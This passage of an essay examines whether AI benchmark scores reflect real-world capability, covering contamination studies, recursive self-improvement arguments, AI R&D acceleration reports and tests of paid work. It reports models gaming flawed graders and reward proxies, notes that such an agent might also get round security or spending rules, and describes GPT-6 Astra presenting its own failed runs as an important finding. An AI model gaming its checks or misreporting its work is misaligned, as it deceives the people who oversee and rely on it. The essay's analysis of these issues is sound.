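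The best-known attempts to check whether contamination and practice had made benchmark rankings meaningless found that they mostly hadn't. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an object-recognition benchmark that researchers had competed on for years, using new photographs and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old photographs came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. If years of competition had only fitted models to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most accuracy.

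In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, modeled on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more readily reproduce the old ones. The strongest models showed almost no drop.

If every model's score is 10 points too high, a buyer can still use the scores to choose between models, but they will mislead someone who has to decide whether any model is good enough. Rankings are also much more likely to stay correct when the models differ widely in ability than when they are close. In METR's study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models.

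Maths competitions regularly supply new questions. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues began testing models on competition problems as soon as the organisers published them, before any developer could train on them. They found strong signs that many models had been trained on the 2024 AIME problems. The best models still did very well on new and harder competitions, so most of their ability did not come from training on the test questions.

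Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new questions each time they are run. Roig built one for office work, with tasks such as searching files and analysing spreadsheets, and randomised the details so that no model should see exactly the same test twice. Across 35 model versions, newer models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 did not always beat their predecessors, although they generally do on older benchmarks. This comparison is harder to interpret than the ImageNet one because the tasks are different in kind as well as new, so the newer models may have been worse at office work even if their scores on older benchmarks were not inflated. Roig also works for Kamiwaza AI, which is promoting the benchmark as a standard for businesses.

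These comparisons suggest that inflated scores and real progress usually occur together. The inflation matters most in comparisons between similar models and in claims that a model has reached a particular level.

### Is beating the grader a form of intelligence?

Points gained by exploiting a flawed test can be evidence of skill, but not of the skill that people use the score to judge. A model that copies a fix from a project's history has to suspect that the fix is there, find it and adapt it to the code. Doing this at work would save a human programmer time, and nobody would call it cheating. GPT-5.2's memory of old release notes would also help anyone who uses that software. But neither skill helps with a new problem in a company's private code, where there is no earlier fix to find or remember.

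Other exploits need no skill. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, training reinforced longer, more jargon-filled texts until the legal model wrote little else and became almost useless at the task. The model didn't have to understand its reward for this to happen. In the OpenAI experiment, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. When an exploit comes from training, it is better evidence about the training process than about the model's intelligence.

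An evaluator can separate programming skill from the ability to find loopholes by fixing the flaw in the grader and running the test again. The new score is better evidence of programming skill, and the evaluator can test the ability to find loopholes separately. That ability may be more relevant to power than programming is, since an agent that can get around a grader might also get around a company's security or spending rules. But a company can close a loophole once it discovers it, unlike a benchmark's grader, which stays the same however often a model exploits it.

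## Could AI reach superintelligence by improving against tests alone?

Customers eventually notice when a high-scoring model does their work badly. A developer would lose that check if AI systems built their own successors inside a data centre, with only tests to show whether each change had helped. Many people in the industry expect something close to this. They think that once AI can do AI research, each generation will build a better one, and that this could soon produce a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that such a closed laboratory would mostly produce rising scores.

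### Where practice comes from

Reed claims that AI systems become good at the particular things they practise rather than drawing on one general ability. He points to models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar examination but were far from able to practise law, and still lost at noughts and crosses. Developers now train models in practice environments, which are simulated tasks that reward success. Reed says that at Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, one engineer spends a week on each to fix a single observed failure. Like Burnham, he takes this piecemeal work as a sign that training on one task does little to improve performance on others.

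AI could learn programming from the internet because programmers had published huge amounts of code, their finished work, there for other reasons. For most other jobs, Reed argues, people have published only descriptions, commentary and advice. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, people would have needed tens of billions of hours to get AI programming to its present level, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position now. He is fairly confident, for example, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

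A laboratory might try to simulate the missing practice, but someone has to know what success looks like before they can build a good simulator. An AI trying to make its successor better at winning presidential elections could raise the successor's score in a simulated election, but it would need real voters to find out whether the simulation was any good. Reed adds a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how many customers will buy a new product, because they haven't decided yet.

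The argument about recognising success is the stronger of the two. In the reward model experiments, quality stopped improving once optimisation had used up the information in the comparisons behind the ratings, and a closed laboratory could hit the same limit with any fixed set of tests. The argument about markets is weaker because companies also launch products without knowing what customers will choose, and some still guess better than others. An AI would only have to guess better than its rivals, who don't know either.

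Reed also cites METR's finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. He concludes that developers can raise the score without producing more usable work. That goes too far, because the study did not find that acceptance rates had stayed the same.

Reed expects superintelligence to come, but through slow, expensive work in real businesses, where feedback from voters, customers and profits corrects the errors that tests miss.

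### Skill and the speed of learning it

François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) helps to show where Reed's argument applies. Chollet wrote that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can give a program that skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years when it beat the world champions, and it could still play only a small share of the game's more than 100 characters.

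Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula for a system that has reached a given level of skill is

*intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]*

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Chollet defines all three quantities using the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's measure.

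Suppose two systems both do a company's accounts with 95% accuracy, but one needed a million practice ledgers to learn how and the other needed 50. A customer who only wants the accounts done would be served equally well by either. But if the next job comes with only 200 past examples, the second system can probably learn it and the first can't. Efficient learning matters most where practice is scarce, which Reed says is almost everywhere. A laboratory that improved only its models' skills would need new material for every field, and much more of it than a laboratory that improved how efficiently its models learn.

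Chollet also built a test of efficient learning, the ARC puzzles, each of which follows a new rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. Developers can train for this too. OpenAI trained its o3 model on most of the public training puzzles before it scored very highly in December 2024. The test puzzles were new, so the score could not have come from memorised answers, but the training makes it hard to tell how much of it came from efficient learning.

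### Worlds that do not repeat

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) goes much further than Reed and argues that general intelligence in machines is impossible. The argument relies on the mathematical idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time in one long run equals the average across many separate runs.

In an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average across all gamblers rises by 5% a round, so if each starts with £100, the average reaches about £13,000 after 100 rounds. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so after 100 rounds a typical gambler has 52p left, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average.

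The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that a system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike any before, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance. In their view, a benchmark is a fixed sample from fixed conditions, so a high score can't show that a model will cope when conditions change.

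Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a system can do well without one. A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and then flips it forever. No single run shows the average of both coins, so the process isn't ergodic, yet anyone who watches for a while can predict the flips about as well as possible. Even in Peters's gamble, a player who understands the odds and stakes a quarter of their money each round will typically turn £100 into about £186 after 100 rounds. The difficulty comes from change that follows no learnable pattern, and Landgrebe and Smith don't show how much of human life is like that.

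They also say that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation. They accept that brains are entirely physical, so some physical systems can evidently do this. They answer that nobody can model a brain well enough to copy it. But a machine might cope with new situations in another way, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. They predict that models will fail on material absent from their training, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems having proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

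Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove their case, since flaws in a programming test show only that the test is bad. They also acknowledge that models keep improving on tests designed to resist contamination, though by smaller amounts.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumed that systems with more of some ability can build systems with even more of it, and that other abilities people care about at least loosely correlate with it.

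Critics reply that research gets harder as it advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining the usual growth in computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whether AI research would speed up or slow down depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

Suppose the number of computers stays fixed, so that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, who then get through twice as much research. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Each doubling then takes

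*2^(1/r − 1)*

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long. Starting with a doubling that takes a year, the whole endless series would finish in 3.4 years, though physical limits would stop it earlier. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software in 2024 and got values on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. If extra copies of an AI researcher add less than the calculation assumes, perhaps because they share the same blind spots, *r* must be higher for progress to accelerate.

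Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that the acceleration would eventually end. If AI research made several years' progress in a few months and then slowed down, governments and companies would still have little time to react.

The formula describes software's efficiency at whatever the researchers can measure, so *r* could be well above 1 in a laboratory whose models improved only at research and on benchmarks. Reed can accept all of Good's argument about machines designing better machines, but he disagrees with Chalmers's other assumption, that the abilities people care about would improve along with the ability to do AI research.

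### Ways around the shortage of practice

Skills might transfer from work that a computer can check to work that it can't, much as learning to predict text gave early language models many other skills. Reed replies that companies have used reinforcement learning heavily for over a year and have shown no comparable transfer. But AI research may need less transfer than it seems. A laboratory can test a model's idea on a small training run and reward the model if the idea works, or ask the model to forecast the results of experiments and grade its forecasts. This could train research judgement entirely inside a data centre, although it would not directly improve skill at diplomacy or nursing.

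Better learning methods would also help. Reed says that past gains came largely from better data, and that greater efficiency doesn't help without relevant data. But how much data is relevant depends on the learner. A medical student learns a lot from a surgery textbook before ever operating, but still needs years of supervised operations. More efficient learning therefore probably reduces the need for practice without removing it.

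A laboratory might not need to teach its AI every job if it could build one that learned each job once it started work. Copies could work in thousands of places and pool what they learned. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. They could make some progress, though, by withholding the data they already have on one field, such as a branch of chemistry, and timing how quickly each method learns that field from scratch. Such a test would be less informative about fields like politics, where results take years and nobody agrees on how to score them.

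If an AI of this kind worked, Reed would still be right that it had to leave the laboratory to become widely capable. But he calls the need for slow deployment great news, and deployment that took only weeks would be much less reassuring.

Laboratories also use their own models to write software, so they can see whether the code is useful. Reed accepts this exception in a footnote, and extends it to some marketing, communications and legal work. He also accepts that a laboratory could build factories and record the workers, but he thinks this would take so much time and money that progress would still depend on the wider economy. The leading laboratories are already connected to that economy because they sell their models to many kinds of businesses, though those businesses may refuse to share their records.

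### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If Reed is right, AI research should be among the first fields to speed up, because the laboratories have the code, the experiments and the users in one place. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They spent 11 weeks inside the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

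The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This is evidence of faster progress on benchmarks, but the index would also rise quickly in Reed's closed laboratory, so it doesn't show whether he or his critics are right.

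The cause is uncertain too. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. People can also speed up progress by inventing a better method, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models. Outsiders can't properly check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

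The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. These self-reports may be far too high, but they could be roughly right for part of the work. If AI did half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's September findings, warns that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

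METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is some evidence against Reed's expectation that data will run short. But METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the investigation, and its main measure covers tasks for which labs already have plenty of data.

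OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents completed tasks that the company's own researchers gave them, which is closer to real work than a test is. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

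These figures measure more than benchmark performance, but they cover little outside software. They also depend on which tasks researchers delegate to the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a change in the tasks delegated may explain part of the rise. If researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the success rate would have risen even if the models hadn't improved. If they had started giving the agents harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models, although some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with an agent.

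*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same findings, reports that agents succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. It also reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although agents' working time per researcher had grown elevenfold in a few months. The benefit of that work may take longer to appear in the index.

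Google DeepMind has published similar figures on its agents' success at tasks of different lengths, but for only one period, so they can't show a trend. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments at OpenAI. He compares these times with projections from benchmark scores, which imply six to nine hours. METR had expected a gap of up to ten times, because experts work faster on familiar code than the programmers who set the benchmark times, but the actual gap is three or four times as large as that. Agents still fail one in five tasks that would take a person about a quarter of an hour, so length can't be the only obstacle. They may lack knowledge that colleagues never write down, as Reed would predict.

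### Can AI write its own tests?

In November 2026 METR also published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which includes results for tasks that depend on judgement. Models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, which METR staff scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. That improvement is hard to reconcile with staff finding none of the evaluations useful, unless an evaluation could meet the bar without being useful.

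The improvement is some evidence that skill at checkable work carries over to judgement, though developers may have trained for this kind of task directly. It matters more to Reed's argument than a higher benchmark score would, because a closed laboratory would depend on AI to invent its tests and practice environments. If the AI does this badly, each new generation will train on its predecessor's mistakes about what good work looks like. If it learns to design tests that experts find useful, the laboratory could make much of its own practice material, at least in fields where experts can recognise good work without testing it in the real world.

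## Do higher-scoring AI systems change more in the world?

Experts can often recognise good work by comparing it with a professional's. Several research groups now test AI systems this way, on tasks that resemble paid work. The results are a closer measure of impact than ordinary benchmark scores, although a client may like a piece of work and never use it.

### Paid and professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, based OpenAI's test of professional work on 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include preparing a price quotation for medical equipment and compiling a report on an insurance claim. There are 1,320 tasks, and each takes a professional about seven hours. Experts then compare the AI's files with a professional's and choose the better one or call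 it a tie. When OpenAI introduced the test, the best model won or tied a little under half the time. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

The best score that month on a second test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), was only 4%. The test uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as product animations, musical arrangements and interior designs. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost about $600 each. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. Most of the projects involve pictures, video or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than the text and spreadsheets that make up most of GDPval.

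Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The table combines the early results with later ones from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*.

| Date | Best system | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
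| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.25% |

Part of the rise came from better test conditions. The first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while later ones had much longer and could operate graphical programs. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the evaluators extended the time limit and installed more software, so most of the later gain probably came from improvements in the models.

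Such a jump doesn't require a jump in capability. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rise slowly while a test is much too hard and quickly once capability approaches the test's difficulty. With a slope of 0.21, the steeper of the two in Epoch's example, a gain of 15 points on the index would raise a score from 2.5% to 37%. The best models have been gaining about that much each year. In February 2026, models were still below the level that most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index required, and someone could have mistaken their low scores for evidence that progress on benchmarks wasn't reaching paid work.

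Over a year or more, benchmark scores and performance on paid work have risen together. But models with similar scores can differ widely in how much paid work they complete. The news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch's index in June 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, though the comparison isn't exact because the evaluators tested the ordinary GPT-5.5, not the Pro version. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25% of projects on that index, behind much older systems.

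The evaluators also tried replacing human judges with AI ones. The AI judges ranked the AI systems in the right order, but they gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws, and current AI systems are bad at operating such software. A developer who used the AI judges to train a system would risk rewarding it for more pictures like this one.

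Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, so 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A manager would still have rejected or revised all of this work, so the models weren't close to doing 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

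*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. But Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test difficult but also hides the progress most likely to change how people work.

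The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of office projects whose facts are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Fable 5 had the best results, yet it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. All-or-nothing pass rates are low partly because missing one criterion fails the whole task. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. Whether the missed criteria matter depends on the job, since a forgotten chart title is easy to fix but a wrong figure in a contract may not be.

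The value of a given pass rate also depends on how long it takes to check the work. Imagine a freelancer with a 29-hour project who lets an AI try it first, spends three hours checking the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. With a pass rate of 4%, she spends 31 hours on average, two more than if she had ignored the AI. With a pass rate of 16% she spends 27 hours, and with 41% only 20. A model can therefore improve a great deal on a test before it saves anyone any time, and then begin to save a lot. (A failed attempt may contain usable parts, which would make the AI worth trying sooner.)

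Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could replace the people who do the kind of work being tested. Both tests give the AI everything it needs in one brief. But clients and employers often work out what they want only after seeing a draft, and they expect a worker to know the company's policies and earlier decisions. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead people to delegate more tasks to AI and spend more of their own time planning and checking.

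### Trials with working programmers

A randomised trial can show whether AI saves people time, including the time they spend checking its work. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

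Earlier trials had found large benefits. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported that ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for short writing tasks by 40% and improved the quality of their work. But those tasks were self-contained, like most benchmark tasks. METR's programmers already knew their projects in detail and had high standards for them, so the AI could help them less and its mistakes mattered more.

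METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks done with AI took 18% less time for the original group and 4% less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes these figures as unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to take part.

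Programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial understates the benefit. If all tasks took equally long and AI halved the time for a third of them without affecting the rest, it would save 17% of the total time. If programmers held back half of the tasks it helped with, the trial would find a saving of only 10%. Becker and colleagues therefore think AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much.

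Comparing two AI models avoids this problem because nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a script for training AI models. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

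This trial tests the link between score and effect more directly than the others, because only the model differed between the groups. But the task was especially favourable to AI, because a computer can measure how fast a script runs, so the model can try many changes and keep those that work. One task like this can't show how much a better model would help with a job where success is harder to measure.

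A US export-control order created an accidental experiment on 12 June 2026 by cutting off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Most of the programmers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarises an analysis by Yining Hua of Harvard, who found that the amount of these programmers' work that projects accepted barely changed. Five upgrades to better models during 2026 also brought no reliable increase. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than moving to a better model.

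Hua's evidence is observational, and the programmers may have put off their hardest tasks until Fable 5 came back. The number of accepted changes also doesn't measure their difficulty or value. Still, the two results are compatible, because METR measured how quickly people finished a piece of work, while Hua measured how much work a project's reviewers accepted. If the reviewers can handle only 100 changes a week, the project can accept at most 100, however fast the programmers write them.

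### Solving problems that no test contains

In 2026, AI systems also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859.

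Contamination can't explain these results as it does some benchmark scores, because the proofs did not exist for a model to memorise. The closest to an exception is the Navier–Stokes problem, where Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accuses OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denies having had access to their work. Even if Buckmaster were right, the agents would have started with an approach but no finished proof.

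Exploiting the grader is also hard in mathematics, though not impossible. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, so a model could in principle prove a slightly different, easier statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the proof through several independent programs and confirmed that it proved the right statement. The models' mathematical ability goes beyond taking tests.

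It is harder to say how often such attempts succeed, because companies announce their successes and rarely list their failures. OpenAI and a company called Onava did report the failures in a laboratory experiment they announced in November. An early version of GPT-6.2 proposed small proteins that might attach to five targets linked to cancer and immune disorders, and specialised software helped complete and select the designs. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 attached to their intended target, with at least one success for each of the five.

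Familiarity with test questions could not have affected whether the proteins attached. But attachment, like a test score, is a proxy, because a protein can attach to its target and do nothing for a patient, or be poisonous at the dose required. Only later trials can show whether it works and is safe.

### Is a solved problem a proxy?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, apply similar reasoning to their own field. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution almost always contained new ideas, which other mathematicians studied and simplified over many years until students could learn them from a textbook. Companies that use famous problems as a benchmark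 can collect solutions without any of this happening.

This would be an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. Solutions came with understanding when people produced them, but may not when machines do. The medallists also fear active harm. Supervisors give students problems to develop their skills. Rushed announcements leave no time to write the ideas up properly or credit earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

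Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher, takes the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. For example, they came to accept computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces in much the same way. He works at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems, but his historical examples are sound.

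The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports both sides. By the end of November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published an explanation of the proof's central steps, so people could extract ideas from 17 million lines of code within days. But experts were eager to study this proof because the hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If AI systems prove thousands of lesser theorems a month, most of the proofs may go unread, and the medallists' argument applies best to those.

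A proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption. The practical change is modest, though, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They wanted a proof mainly for the new methods they expected it to contain.

### More output, less effect

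Software has the same gap between producing something and making a difference with it. AI systems can now find security flaws in real programs that people had already checked for mistakes, which is good evidence of capability. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else, and persuades users to install it. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar AI may find the same flaw. An AI can write the fix too, but a maintainer still has to find time to review it.

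Ordinary software companies have run into the same shortage of reviewers. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who examined records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After a company introduced AI agents, its programmers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers asked to have corrected nearly doubled. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

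A study of individual programmers found that less of the gain was lost between writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the study, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives their figures for agents that work alongside a programmer: 741% more lines of code, 65% more submitted changes and 20% more releases.

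Lines of code were never a good measure of a programmer's work, and they are a much worse one now that a machine can write thousands in a minute. Releases are a better measure, and a 20% or 30% increase in them is a substantial effect. Chen and Stratton may have found no such effect because changes at a large company must pass through more people than an independent programmer's do.

Demirer and his colleagues also found that more apps reached the popular app stores without a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have only so much time for apps, so that even excellent new ones would mostly take users from old ones. We can't tell from total downloads which explanation is right, or whether people now have better apps than before.

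### What economic data can show

If AI were changing the whole economy, the effect should eventually show up in productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising around computers. Hong and colleagues refer to a similar paradox today, in which AI overtakes people on one benchmark after another while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly.

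A simple approximation shows how large the effect would have to be before anyone could see it:

*productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work*

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of work over ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more between years, so nobody could detect a change that small.

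Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of much weaker models. If AI affected 20% of work and cut its cost by 30%, the gain would be 6%. Spread over ten years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at first but clear by the end. A lack of visible change in national statistics is therefore evidence against an enormous effect today, but it is consistent with either a moderate effect or almost none. It is also poor evidence about what the next generation of models will do.

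An increase in economic growth would also be hard to interpret. Building a data centre adds to a country's output immediately, even if the models it runs turn out to be useless. Companies that adopt AI early may be better managed than their rivals, in which case they would have grown faster anyway. Some of the most impressive results, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or fixing a flaw in time to prevent a cyberattack, hardly appear in the growth figures because they have no market price.

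Company records avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare the same company before and after it adopts AI. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in overall employment linked to AI use at the companies they studied. But their data end in March 2026, when the best AI system failed about 96% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. By November the best system failed 59%, and no comparable study has yet covered those eight months.

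## Which measures come closer to real-world effect?

Between February and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4% to 41%. By November, the best system could complete about ten times as many projects, but that doesn't make it ten times as capable. Most scores have no natural unit, so one more point doesn't stand for a fixed amount of anything people care about.

The main set of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems, has 300 problems, so a model whose score rises from 30% to 50% has solved 60 more. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one technique that 60 similar problems need. Someone would have to read the problems to find out. And if half the problems were about equally hard, scores would jump when models reached that level and then stall, even if the models improved steadily.

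The lack of units matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Suppose the best score on a test is 50% one year, 75% the next and 87.5% the year after. Progress seems to be slowing if we look at the score, because the second gain is half the first, but it looks steady if we look at the error rate, which halved each year.

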